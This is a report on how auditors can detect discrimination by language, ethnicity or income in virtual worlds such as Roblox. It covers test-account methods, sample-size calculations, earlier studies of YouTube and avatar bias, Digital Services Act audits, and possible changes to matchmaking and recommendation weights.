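Outsiders can't read a platform's logs, but they can open test accounts, which auditors also call sock puppets, and record what happens to each one. If two accounts differ only in their language setting, and the platform keeps assigning one of them to slower servers, the setting is the likely cause.

Researchers have used test accounts mainly on social media. No audit appears to have used them to look for discrimination by ethnicity, language, religion or income in a virtual world. An auditor therefore has to adapt the method from studies of feeds and videos to places where the test account meets real people.

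### What a pair of accounts can show

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, express the aim as a formula:

effect = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

E means an average, and Y is the result the auditor is studying, such as whether a visit leads to a fast server. The account's behaviour, π, stays the same while one piece of data changes from s₀ to s₁. Suppose accounts with the German setting get a fast server on 50% of visits, and identically behaving accounts with the Turkish setting get one on 40%. The effect of changing the setting from German to Turkish is then minus 10 percentage points.

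A test like this can miss unequal treatment that depends on how people play. People with the Turkish setting may also play different games and at different hours from other players. If a recommender ignored the setting but learned from those habits, two accounts with identical behaviour would see the same home page, while real Turkish speakers could still get a worse one. To test for that, the auditor can give both accounts the same settings and vary what they do, for instance by having one spend a week in worlds popular with Turkish speakers.

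### The procedure, step by step

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, compared what TikTok showed to minors and adults in December 2025. Each pair of accounts had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest. Their procedure needs only a few changes to test the language setting on Roblox:

1. Write down one question and one outcome, such as whether the Turkish setting makes a player in Berlin less likely to get a server with a delay below 50 milliseconds. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%.
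2. Open the accounts in pairs on the same day, and toss a coin to decide which one gets the Turkish setting. Give both the same age, avatar and voice chat setting.
3. Warm up both accounts in the same way, so that the system has something to learn from. Solarova and colleagues spent a day on this, and each account searched for its topic and watched up to 25 relevant videos. On Roblox, both accounts should play the same worlds for the same number of minutes, because matchmaking uses recent playing time.
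4. Run both accounts at the same times. The TikTok pairs ran in parallel for an hour a day over ten days.
5. Record everything the system offers, including worlds that the account never opens. For each server, note the delay, the number of players and the languages in any chat the account can see.
6. Compare the accounts within each pair. If the German account had the better average in 15 of 20 pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

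TikTok largely kept interest-based targeting out of the formal advertisements it showed to minors. But promotional videos outside its advertising system, many of them unlabelled, closely matched the minors' interests. A company can therefore follow a rule in the system it covers while a similar practice to the one it restricts continues in another. An auditor who found equal treatment in Roblox's matchmaking would still have to test the home page.

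Roblox's age check limits what test accounts can do, because few auditors could find a different adult to pass the face scan for each of 100 accounts. Accounts that haven't passed can still be used to test some of the matchmaking. Their Text Chat score is 0 on every server, so differences in that score can't mask the effect of language. But results from these accounts apply most directly to the roughly one-third of daily users who haven't completed the check.

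### Location, device, account age and drift

Using two test phones on the same office network would spoil a test of Roblox's matchmaking. The phones would share an IP address, so matchmaking would treat them like friends and usually put them on the same server, whatever their language settings. The test needs a separate internet connection for each phone and accounts that are not friends on Roblox.

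Many auditors use proxy servers, which relay a connection so that it seems to come from elsewhere. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that some proxies weren't in the country their provider had stated. On Roblox, a proxy would also change the connection delay, which is one of the signals. Ordinary connections in the same part of Berlin take longer to arrange but are much more reliable.

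The phones in each pair should be the same model and run the same software. One may still have a weaker battery or antenna, so the auditor should swap them halfway through the test. The accounts should also be the same age, because a platform may treat new accounts differently while it collects data on them or checks them for fraud.

Drift means that the system changes during or after the test. Running both accounts at the same time protects the comparison from changes that affect everyone, but not from the platform's experiments, which may give two users different versions of an algorithm on the same day. To measure how much these experiments change the results, the auditor can add pairs of identical accounts. If the home pages of identical accounts have only 70% of their worlds in common, an overlap of 68% between a German and a Turkish account is little evidence of discrimination.

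Platforms also ban test accounts. TikTok banned five during the audit in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned test accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. Bans can distort a comparison if they fall more often on one group, because only the remaining accounts produce results. The auditor should therefore include bans by group in the test results.

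The same researchers tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok and found that the results often couldn't be reproduced and soon went out of date. An audit of a virtual world will probably go out of date just as fast, so auditors should set a date to repeat it.

### How many accounts are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between 50% and 40% of visits leading to a fast server. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of independent visits needed in each group is

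n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large, 50% against 45%, would take about four times as many visits.

Visits by the same account aren't independent, because they share a phone, a connection and a history. If each account makes m visits and the correlation between them is ρ, the auditor must multiply n, the number of visits per group, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten visits per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and each group needs about 730 visits.

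| Visits per account | Visits per group | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 10 | About 730 | About 73 |
| 50 | About 2,270 | About 45 |

Adding visits per account soon stops helping. Even with unlimited visits, each group would need about 39 accounts, because repeat visits don't average out random differences between accounts. The calculation treats the two groups as independent, so an auditor could use fewer accounts if paired accounts tend to get similar results.

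Solarova and colleagues analysed 7,095 videos from only six accounts, one for each combination of age group and interest. The large contrasts they found are hard to attribute to chance, but a 10-point difference in servers would be much harder to establish with so few accounts.

Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 American election. Each account played one of 14 invented characters with different backgrounds and politics, and a language model chose what the character would do with each post. For each character, 20 accounts formed a baseline, and three more sets of 20 differed from it in apparent location, age or gender.

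Averaged over all the characters, changing these traits made little difference to how much political or toxic content X's algorithm added. For particular characters it did affect the amount, sometimes increasing it and sometimes reducing it. About twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of them may be false alarms. Similarly, the Turkish setting on Roblox could help players in a conversation game and slow them down in a shooting game. An auditor who pooled the two might find no effect, so an audit needs enough accounts in each type of game.

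### The closest language audit: Kyrgyz and Russian on YouTube

The nearest thing to an audit of Elif's situation comes from Kyrgyzstan, where parents blamed YouTube for their children's preference for Russian over Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes a test of that suspicion. Software opened YouTube 232 times in the capital, Bishkek, and 232 times in the village of Kochkor, each time as a new user with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. The researchers avoided the problem with proxies by using computers in Kyrgyzstan.

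Only 0.06% of people in the region around Kochkor are native Russian speakers, compared with 23% in Bishkek. Yet the home page in Kochkor showed slightly more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but a page that reflected local speech would have been overwhelmingly Kyrgyz.

The disadvantage was greatest for children. The researchers searched for topics that interest children and topics that interest adults, using equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms. The odds of getting a Kyrgyz video were about an eighth as high for the children's topics as for the adults' topics. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as the game title Minecraft, brought up mostly Russian results.

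In another experiment, each simulated user watched ten videos and then browsed. Users who had watched Russian children's videos, or adult videos in Russian or Kyrgyz, then saw mostly videos in the same language, but users who had watched Kyrgyz children's videos did not. Real parents had run into the same problem. When one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children ended up watching almost entirely in English.

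These results don't show whether YouTube ranked Kyrgyz children's videos too low or had few of them. An auditor of a virtual world should count the available worlds in each language before blaming the ranking. Auditing in a small language can also take a lot of labour. No available software could recognise spoken Kyrgyz, so at least two students labelled each of the study's 10,741 videos by hand.

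Auditors can also measure how much a user must do to change what the system offers. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping, steer TikTok towards a chosen topic. The account it controlled received about twice as much negative content on mental health as a control account. An auditor could use similar software to count how many visits a new account needs before its home page offers mostly Turkish worlds, and compare that with the number needed for German worlds.

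### What testers have done inside Roblox

Researchers have already used test accounts on Roblox, though to study child safety rather than discrimination. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, commissioned the pilot when the Online Safety Bill was a draft. Revealing Reality's *Avatar Methodology Pilot study* describes how researchers modelled 15 accounts on five real children and ran them on Roblox and eight other platforms. They interviewed the children, watched short recordings of their screens and then imitated their habits for 10 to 15 minutes a day over four weeks.

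The agency concluded that the method was useful but that the pilot had too little data to imitate each child reliably. It also advised against using such accounts to compare platforms. The researchers could copy a child who followed famous video makers, but not one who mainly talked to friends, because the pilot's ethical rules restricted contact with ordinary users. This limit matters even more in a virtual world, where other players are much of the attraction.

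Revealing Reality's *A digital playground?* (April 2025) used one Roblox account for a nine-year-old and one for a 42-year-old. The two could join the same games and talk in public chat. After the testers changed the child's age to 13 and entered a phone number, voice chat and private messages became available. An audit of discrimination works the same way, by changing one characteristic and observing what follows.

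The agency needed only a few accounts because it was testing fixed permissions. If one 13-year-old's account can open voice chat, others with the same settings probably can too. But the Language signal only makes some servers more likely than others, so an auditor needs many visits to detect its effect.

Revealing Reality's *Four months on* (2025) repeated the exercise in August and September with accounts aged 5, 13 and 18. One game that a child's account had entered easily in April seemed to have gone, and another was now closed to under-17s. The testers still met racial slurs in chat, but they didn't measure how often the slurs occurred or whom they targeted. Roblox has since made age checks compulsory for chat, so these results are also out of date.

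*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) describes a way to record what happens on a server without depending on the company. The researchers' software joined public servers in four popular games, filmed the screen and reconnected every hour to reach other servers. It then cropped the footage to the chat window and converted the images to text. The software recovered about 92% of the messages in two hours of footage that the team had transcribed by hand. The team collected 336 hours of footage in 2024 and 2025, and removed usernames and personal details before analysing the text.

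An auditor could use such recordings to estimate which languages people write in on the servers that each test account reaches. Reconnecting doesn't produce a random sample of servers, though, because matchmaking chooses a server to suit the account each time, so the auditor has to record with both accounts in a pair. The auditor also has to check the text recognition separately for each language. If it often misread Turkish letters such as ş and ğ and discarded the uncertain lines, servers would seem to have fewer Turkish speakers than they do.

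### Rules for dealing with real people

Ofcom told the platforms about its pilot in advance and published a notice for the public. This is fair to everyone involved, but a platform that knows about a test might treat the test accounts differently. An independent auditor could instead file a dated plan with a university or regulator and inform the platform afterwards.

In the Ofcom pilot, researchers interacted only with accounts and posts that had at least 1,000 followers or likes, and avoided anyone who seemed to be under 25. In its later Roblox test, Revealing Reality never started a conversation with a stranger, and used its own accounts to test contact between adults and children. An audit of discrimination could protect children in the same way by measuring home pages, delays and server sizes without speaking to anyone, and by testing players' reactions only in spaces for adults.

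A test account can harm a world even if it says nothing. Suppose 500 new players reach a small Kurdish-language world from the home page, and 100 of them leave within a minute. If 73 test accounts also arrive from the home page and leave at once, the early-exit rate rises from 20% to about 30%, and Roblox may show the world to fewer people. Test accounts should therefore stay for more than three minutes and avoid worlds with few visitors.

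Testing with invented accounts can also break a platform's terms of service. Revealing Reality acknowledges that opening an account for a child below the minimum age does so. Kaushik and Hasan say that their recording complied with Roblox's terms, but they didn't run dozens of accounts with invented identities. Morosini and colleagues took advice from a law clinic and cite a 2018 American court decision, which they read as allowing researchers to break terms of service for research. Even if that reading is right, the decision doesn't protect auditors in other countries, and a platform can still close the accounts.

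Morosini and colleagues also disguised their accounts with humanlike pauses and random starting times, as people who run fake accounts for propaganda do. Such disguise is easiest to justify in an audit when the accounts post nothing, as was the case here, and when no less deceptive method would answer the question.

### When other players discriminate

Once Elif is on a server, the other players decide whether to answer, help or ignore her, and they may treat her badly even if the algorithm is fair. An auditor who measures only how a visit turned out could therefore blame the platform for its users' prejudice, or blame the users for discrimination by the algorithm.

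The best-known experiment on such prejudice took place in There.com, a virtual world used without headsets. Paul Eastwick and Wendi Gardner published it in 2009 as *Is It a Game?*. An avatar approached users, said it was on a photo scavenger hunt, and asked them to teleport to a distant beach for a screenshot. In some conversations it first made a much larger request, for screenshots in 50 places, which would take about two hours. Psychologists call this technique door-in-the-face. Most people refuse the large request and then feel some pressure to compromise by agreeing to the smaller one.

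The avatar had either the lightest or the darkest of the three skin tones available to free users, according to a column in Strange Horizons. The door-in-the-face technique, which starts with a large request, raised agreement by about 20% for the light-skinned avatar but by only 8% for the dark-skinned one. The foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a very small request, worked about equally well for both. This may be because door-in-the-face depends on what people think of the person asking, while foot-in-the-door depends on how they see themselves after agreeing to something small.

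Reluctance to teleport with a stranger, which some There.com users raised as an objection, can't explain why the two avatars got different results, because both made the same request. It is harder to rule out that users were reacting to a player's choice of an unusual skin tone rather than to a person they took to be Black. A third avatar with blue skin would have helped to separate these explanations. The avatars also had different names, Josh7899 and Mike1111, and the sample was whoever happened to be in the public areas of one virtual world almost two decades ago.

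No one seems to have replicated the skin-tone result. If the reported figures are percentage points and half of users agree when asked directly, a new experiment would compare agreement rates of 70% and 58%. By the formula above, it would need about 250 people for each skin tone.

In *To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World*, Barbier and Fointiat (2020) repeated the foot-in-the-door part in Second Life, another virtual world, with human avatars, a flower, a balloon and a cube, but didn't vary skin tone. A small first request raised agreement from 32.5% to 71% for human avatars and made almost no difference for the objects.

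The way the researchers counted people matters for any test of prejudice. They excluded the 87 of the 287 people in the foot-in-the-door group who had refused the small first request, and they report that Eastwick and Gardner did the same. Of the remaining 200, 52% agreed to the main request, compared with 34.5% of those whom the avatar asked directly. Counting the 87 as refusals would lower the 52% to 36%, and most of the effect would disappear.

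In There.com, people who refused the dark-skinned avatar's small request would have dropped out of the results. If more people refused it than refused the light-skinned avatar, the later figures could look equal even though people treated the two avatars differently. An auditor should count everyone each avatar approaches.

### What minority users experience

Players can feel unwelcome before anyone speaks to them. *Whose Second Life Is This?* (Lee and Park, 2011) describes two experiments in which people read invented profiles of Second Life residents, with either mostly white avatars or a mixture. In the first experiment, with 59 participants, non-white participants who saw mostly white avatars felt they belonged less and were less inclined to join. In the second, with 64, participants who saw mostly white avatars estimated that more of Second Life's users were white, and the non-white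 participants among them felt more limited than the white ones in choosing a skin colour.

The samples were small, and the participants stated their intentions but didn't have to act on them. But the findings still give auditors a reason to record which avatars appear on recommended worlds and in the shop. A platform could discourage people through the pictures it selects, even if it doesn't place them on a worse server.

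Research in VRChat points to a similar burden. In *Black immersive virtuality*, DeVeaux, Han and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 Black users, who described glitches in avatars, awkward dealings with avatar makers, and having to learn to make avatars themselves to get one that looked right. In an experiment with 41 Black users, those whose avatars differed more from their own bodies felt less present in the virtual world. This correlation doesn't prove that more closely matched avatars would make people feel more present.

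An earlier study by DeVeaux, Han and colleagues, *Exploring the Relationship Between Attribute Discrepancy and Avatar Embodiment*, found a smaller sign of unequal choice. The researchers asked students to make or choose avatars in VRChat or Rec Room, a similar platform. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very different), the 32 Asian students rated the gap between their own skin colour and their avatar's at 2.3, and the 16 white students at 1.8. Of the 11 features compared, only skin colour differed significantly between the groups, so the result could be due to chance.

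Surveys can find problems that test accounts weren't designed to detect. *Experiential disparities in social VR* (2024) draws on written answers from 101 headset owners, 26 of them Black, and describes differences between dominant and marginalised groups in safety, comfort and anonymity. It doesn't estimate how common the problems are. An auditor could start with interviews or a similar survey, then design test accounts around the most common complaints.

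Tests in public worlds also miss much of the social life in VRChat. *To Tango or to Disentangle?* (2026) gives a researcher's account of fieldwork there in 2022. While the researcher was singing with strangers in a public world, another user came up close and repeated a racial slur. The researcher later learned that many adults spend most of their time in private lobbies, partly for safety. A test account in public worlds might therefore meet more abuse than an established user does, and it would not show whether some users are excluded from private lobbies because nobody invites them.

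### A two-by-two design to separate the causes

An auditor can separate the algorithm's effect from other players' prejudice by independently varying the account data that the algorithm uses and the avatar that other players see. A study of helping in an online game similarly treated a player's sex and their avatar's sex as separate variables. According to Innovations Report's *Real stereotypes continue to exist in virtual worlds*, players were less likely to help a woman with a male avatar than a man with a female avatar, so their reactions depended on the combination of player and avatar sex as well as on the avatar.

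For Elif's case, the auditor would vary the language setting and the avatar's skin tone. Each account joins a game through matchmaking, and the auditor notes whether it got a fast server. The avatar then waves at the nearest adult player, and the auditor notes whether that player responds. A wave avoids revealing a language. These results are invented:

| Language setting | Avatar's skin | Fast server | Wave answered |
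|---|---|---|---|
| German | Light | 50% | 60% |
| German | Dark | 50% | 48% |
| Turkish | Light | 40% | 55% |
| Turkish | Dark | 40% | 43% |

The Turkish setting lowers the chance of a fast server by 10 percentage points, whatever the avatar looks like. Players don't influence which server an account gets, so matchmaking is the cause. A dark-skinned avatar lowers the chance of an answer by 12 percentage points with either setting, which suggests that the players are the cause.

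The Turkish setting also lowers the share of waves answered by 5 points, although nobody on the server can see the setting. Matchmaking must have caused this indirectly by choosing servers where people answer less often, perhaps because those servers are fuller or the connection is worse. An auditor who varied only the avatar would have missed this effect.

The auditor could check that explanation by working with a game's builder, who can bypass matchmaking and assign the test accounts to servers at random. If the 5-point gap then disappears, the choice of server caused it. If the gap remains, something else about the accounts must differ, such as a name that gives away the setting.

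Turkish accounts with dark-skinned avatars might also fare worse than the sum of the two separate effects. If players answered only 35% of these accounts' waves instead of the expected 43%, the combination would lower the response rate by another 8 points. Detecting an extra effect of 10 points takes about four times as many trials in total as detecting a simple 10-point difference between two groups.

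The avatars themselves need testing. *VALID* (2023) tested which ethnicity people saw in each avatar in a library of human avatars. When people misidentified an avatar, they mostly took it for Hispanic. An auditor should use several avatars for each group, because with only one, players might be reacting to its hairstyle or face. The auditor should also swap names between groups to avoid a problem like that of Josh and Mike.

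The same design works for other traits. For religion, half of the accounts could have a history of visiting a virtual mosque, and half of the avatars could wear a headscarf. For income, the accounts could differ in phone type or past spending, and the avatars could wear free or expensive clothes. The auditor has to check whether the platform's algorithms also use the avatar's appearance. Roblox's matchmaking doesn't, but a shop's recommender might use the clothes an avatar already wears. Varying the avatar would then change both the data the algorithm receives and what other users see.

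### How players' reactions reach the algorithm

Testers can most clearly separate the algorithm's effects from those of other players on an account's first visit. After that, the platform has records of how other people responded to the account, and its algorithms may use those records.

Suppose a light-skinned avatar has a 10% chance of making a friend on each visit and a dark-skinned avatar has a 6% chance. After 20 visits, about 88% of accounts with light-skinned avatars will have at least one friend, compared with 71% of accounts with dark-skinned avatars. Since Roblox's matchmaking prioritises friends, more of the accounts with dark-skinned avatars will keep starting among strangers. Other players' prejudice then influences where the algorithm sends people, even though the algorithm doesn't use skin colour.

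Recommendation systems can learn from players' prejudice in the same way. If a player leaves a world within a minute because someone insulted her, the system may record the same early exit as if the game had bored her. If this happens to many Black players, a system that predicts what similar users will enjoy may stop recommending sociable worlds to them. This feedback loop could also hurt a builder whose world attracts many Black players, if a few hostile visitors drive them out early.

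Friend suggestions could strengthen or weaken the effect. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions an audit of Twitter in which some test accounts used the platform's friend suggestions to build their networks and others did not. An auditor could make the same comparison in a virtual world and check whether the accounts that followed the suggestions ended up on less mixed servers.

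To find out how much the system has learned from players' prejudice, the auditor can run the two-by-two test for four weeks and then give every account the same avatar. If players treated the accounts differently only because of how they looked, the difference in answered waves should disappear at once. If accounts that used to have dark-skinned avatars still get different servers or home pages, the cause must be in what the platform recorded during those four weeks. The auditor can then remove the accounts' friends and test again. If the accounts now get similar servers but still get different home pages, friendships explain the difference in matchmaking, and the recommender is still using some other part of the record.

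## Auditing from inside the platform, repairing the system and testing the repair

Test accounts show where a system sends a player, but not which other servers had room at that moment, how each one scored, or what happened to everyone else who joined the game that evening. A platform can record all of this. An auditor who can read the records can tell whether Elif got a slow server because the ranking preferred it or because no faster server had room.

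For each join, the auditor needs the player's settings, the servers the player could have joined, the value of every signal and the weights in use at the time. The record should also include what happened next, such as the actual delay, how long the player stayed and whether the session ended in a crash. According to a forum reply under Roblox's beta announcement, the system immediately picks the best of all running servers, so the full list of candidates exists at least briefly. It is unknown whether Roblox stores that list. Roblox's charts for builders go back 90 days but cover only the chosen server.

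Storing every candidate server would be expensive. If each of 138 million daily users joined one game and Roblox logged 1,000 servers per join, the log would grow by 138 billion rows a day. A random 1% of joins would be enough for most purposes, and the platform could keep a larger share of joins by players from small language groups.

### Comparing outcomes in the logs

The simplest method compares how players with different settings fared. In this invented example, all the joins come from Berlin, in the same game and at the same hours, by players with no friends online:

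| Average delay | Turkish setting | German setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chosen server | 70 ms | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| On the fastest server with room | 45 ms | 40 ms | 5 ms |
| Added by the choice of server | 25 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |

An outsider could measure only the top row. The logs show that the available servers account for 5 of the 20 milliseconds and the ranking adds the other 15.

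Auditors can spoil this comparison by adjusting for too much. Comparing players in the same game and hour makes sense, because matchmaking doesn't control when people log in. But comparing only players whose servers had the same mix of languages would hide the effect, since matchmaking created that mix. Joins that follow a friend also need a separate analysis, because the Friends signal overrides everything else.

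The logs alone don't show which signal caused the 15 milliseconds. It could be Language, but players with the Turkish setting may also have unusual playing times, which would affect the Play History signal.

### Rescoring past joins

To isolate one signal, the auditor can take a logged join, change that signal's weight and calculate the scores again. Suppose Elif could have joined three servers that differed only in language and delay:

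| Server | Share with Turkish setting | Extra delay | Score at Language weight 2 | At weight 1 | At weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30 ms | **3.70** | 2.90 | 2.10 |
| B | 10% | 0 ms | 3.20 | 3.10 | **3.00** |
| C | 45% | 10 ms | 3.60 | **3.15** | 2.70 |

The scores count only the Language and Latency signals, and the winning server is in bold. Elif goes to a different server under each weight. The auditor could not work this out from a log that recorded only the winner, A. By repeating the calculation for thousands of joins, the auditor can measure how much of the delay gap the Language signal causes.

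Roblox already lets builders do something similar on a small scale by previewing how a configuration would score mock servers. This helps them catch mistakes in a formula, but mock servers can't show how often real players face a choice like Elif's.

Rescoring can't show how players would have behaved on the other server. The log records that Elif spent 40 minutes on A, but not what she would have done on C, where she might have made a friend or left after two minutes because nobody answered her. Other players' visits to C are a poor guide to how hers would have gone, because the ranking sent them there for reasons that also affect whether they would enjoy it.

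The calculation also treats each join separately. If Elif had gone to C, the share of Turkish speakers there would have risen and the next Turkish speaker would have faced different scores. An auditor can replay a whole evening to capture these knock-on effects, but has to assume how long each player would have stayed.

### A randomised live trial

Only a live trial can measure what players do under a different rule. The platform applies the new rule at random and compares the results with those under the old one. Roblox can do this, since it runs matchmaking experiments itself and offers them to builders.

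Randomly assigning each player to the old or new rule would give misleading results, because players under both rules would share the same servers. If the new rule applied to only 10% of players, they would mostly join servers that the old rule had filled. Separation would hardly change, even if applying the new rule to everyone would end it. Randomly choosing one rule for each hour of a game avoids most of this problem, because the same rule then applies to everyone who joins in that hour.

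Suppose a trial lasts four weeks, or 672 hours, and two players with the Turkish setting join the game each hour. About 672 of their joins fall under each rule. The auditor drops the first 20 minutes of each hour, when servers still hold many players who arrived under the other rule, which leaves about 448 joins per rule. To detect a change from 50% to 40% in the share of fast servers, the auditor needs 385 independent joins per rule, or about 400 if joins within an hour are slightly correlated. Four weeks would be just enough for this group in this game, but a group half the size would need a longer trial or several games.

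Switching between rules every hour can't measure slow effects, because the friends Elif makes under one rule will influence where she goes under the other. To study friendships, Roblox would have to assign each game to one rule for months.

Before a trial, the platform should decide which results will count and when to stop. Playtime and revenue, which Roblox's tools report, could both rise while a small group fares worse. In a trial of the Language weight, the platform should therefore also measure, for each language setting, the delay and the share of players with at least three people to talk to. It might stop the trial early if that share fell by more than five percentage points for any group.

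### What audits under the Digital Services Act have examined

The EU's Digital Services Act could open such records to outsiders. It requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises, so auditors could in principle use all three methods.

The first audits did much less than that. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first published reports, in which the accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. It compared how the auditors checked three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not using sensitive data such as ethnicity to target advertisements.

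EY compared what YouTube recommended before and after changing a user's options, but didn't report how much the recommendations changed. In nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG wrote that it couldn't obtain enough evidence about TikTok's recommender over the whole period, and TikTok got a negative conclusion. TikTok got a worse result than platforms whose auditors had tested no more thoroughly, because its auditors admitted a limit.

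The checks on minors and sensitive data were also weak. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separates minors from adults, but they published no figure. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users state. To check for targeting by sensitive data, auditors looked at lists of permitted options, blocked keywords or contracts with advertisers. None of these checks would detect software that sorted people by a proxy for sensitive data, such as their language setting.

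Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe better tests. They also didn't examine how auditors checked compliance with the duty to assess risks to fundamental rights, which matters most for discrimination. They propose wider use of test accounts, which would reveal more than checking the settings menu. Auditors should also use platforms' internal data, which they have a right to access.

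None of the four reports covers a virtual world, and no other known published audit does. Roblox comes under stricter duties in January 2027. The platforms in the study came under the same duties in August 2023 and published their audits in late 2024. On a similar timetable, Roblox would publish its first audit around spring 2028.

Article 40 of the act separately lets researchers ask a platform directly for public data, or apply to a national regulator for access to internal data about risks in the EU. The rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. If Roblox doesn't store records of rejected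 servers, researchers can't obtain them this way.

Researchers have had difficulty getting access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A virtual world also has less public data than a social network, because most activity on its servers doesn't produce public posts.

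### Halving the Language weight

Suppose an audit finds that the Language signal causes most of the extra delay for players with the Turkish setting, and Roblox halves its weight from 2 to 1. In the earlier choice between a server where 80% of players share Elif's setting and a faster one where 10% do, the first server's lead from language falls from 1.4 points to 0.7. Each millisecond of delay still lowers a server's score by 0.03 points, so the lead now offsets about 23 milliseconds of extra delay instead of 47.

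The table follows 1,000 invented joins by players with the Turkish setting who face this choice:

| Extra delay on the mostly Turkish server | Joins | Choice at weight 2 | Choice at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 23 ms | 500 | Mostly Turkish server | Mostly Turkish server |
| 23 to 47 ms | 300 | Mostly Turkish server | Faster server |
| Above 47 ms | 200 | Faster server | Faster server |

Only the 300 joins in the middle row change. If they save 35 milliseconds each, the average delay over all 1,000 joins falls by 10.5 milliseconds. Suppose 200 of the 300 are by players who speak fluent German, as Elif might. They get a faster game and lose little. The other 100 are by players who speak only Turkish. On a server with 20 players, they now find two who share their setting instead of 16. If a report gave only the average delay, these players would appear to have benefited from the change.

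Halving the weight also makes it harder to fill a server with speakers of a small language. At weight 2, the server's lead in language could make up for a rival server being up to 70 percentage points fuller, but at weight 1 it can make up for only 35 points.

Lowering the Language weight may not reduce separation. In the earlier example, two half-full servers began with a 60 to 40 split between Turkish and German settings and ended at 80 to 20. Lowering the weight to 1 changes no player's choice, so the final split is the same. The second arrival, who has the German setting, picks the slightly fuller server only if the weight falls below about 0.42. That changes the choices of later arrivals, and the servers end at 55 to 45. Roblox should therefore test several weights, because a moderate cut can make some players lose their language match without making the servers any less divided.

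Removing the signal would be the easiest option to explain, but also the hardest on people who speak only a minority language. A visible on/off setting would suit both Elif and her cousin, but most players never change a default, and every extra setting makes the menu harder for children to use.

### Mixing players without isolating them

Roblox's "Diversify" option can scatter a small group so widely that each member plays without any of the others, so it would be a poor replacement for matching by language. It works better for categories with a few large groups, such as character roles in a team game, where the main drawback is that friends in the same group may have to play apart.

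For language, the system could reward a server for having enough speakers and then stop. Roblox already scores friends this way, since one friend on a server earns the full score and a second adds nothing. With a target of three speakers, the language score would be

min(number of players who share the setting, 3) / 3

A server with 16 Turkish speakers and one with three would both score 1, so Elif would join the faster one. This would hurt games in which ten players must coordinate, because three speakers aren't enough. The signals that builders can create for categories use only shares of players, so Roblox would probably have to add this one itself.

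### Repairing recommendations

Roblox could limit the influence of spending on recommendations by capping how much each player's purchases count. In the earlier comparison of two worlds with 1,000 players each, ten big spenders put the first ahead of the second, where 400 players spent a little. If no player counted for more than 100 Robux, the average would be 1 Robux per player in the first world and 20 in the second, so the second would lead. But players who spend nothing would still add nothing to a world's average, and niche worlds with a few devoted buyers would lose visitors. Using spending only to break near-ties would help poorer players more, but would probably cost the platform more revenue.

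Crashes should be measured separately from other early exits. In the earlier example, crashes raised a game's early-exit rate from 20% to 36%, and the 20% figure better indicates whether people like the game. But ignoring crashes altogether would send more people to games their phones can't run. The recommender could instead rank such a game lower only for people with the affected phones. Builders would then lose some of that audience until they fixed the problem, and Roblox would need reliable crash reports, which a phone can't always send when it runs out of memory.

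Roblox could guarantee worlds from small communities a trial with users who understand the language. With 200 test visitors instead of the 50 in the earlier example, the chance that a good world fails by bad luck falls from 22% to about 5%. If 2% of users who see the world in their list open it, reaching 200 visitors takes 10,000 appearances. A more popular world that 5% of users open would get 500 visits from the same appearances, so each trial loses about 300 visits. Running 1,000 trials would lose 300,000 visits, which is little on a platform with 138 million daily users. Roblox would also have to stop builders from mislabelling worlds to get the guarantee.

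### Correcting estimators and offering appeals

Retraining an age estimator on more dark-skinned teenagers deals with the errors directly, but the company must collect more images of children's faces. Recalibration takes less work. If the software overestimates one group's age by a year on average, the company can subtract a year from its estimates for that group. But the system would have to know each player's skin tone and treat people differently because of it, which raises legal problems with both sensitive data and direct discrimination. Recalibration also corrects only the average error and doesn't make individual estimates less scattered.

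A platform can add a safety margin without data on users' groups. Suppose the system accepts someone as 16 or over only if it estimates an age of at least 17 and a half. With the mean error of 1.4 years from the earlier example, the share of children aged 14 and a half who pass as 16 falls from 20% to 4%. In a group with a mean error of 2.1 years, it falls from 28% to 13%. The risk falls in both groups, but the second group's risk is now about three times the first group's, compared with 1.4 times before. In the group with the smaller error, the share of 17-year-olds whom the system wrongly treats as under 16 also rises from 28% to 61%, and they would need another way to prove their age.

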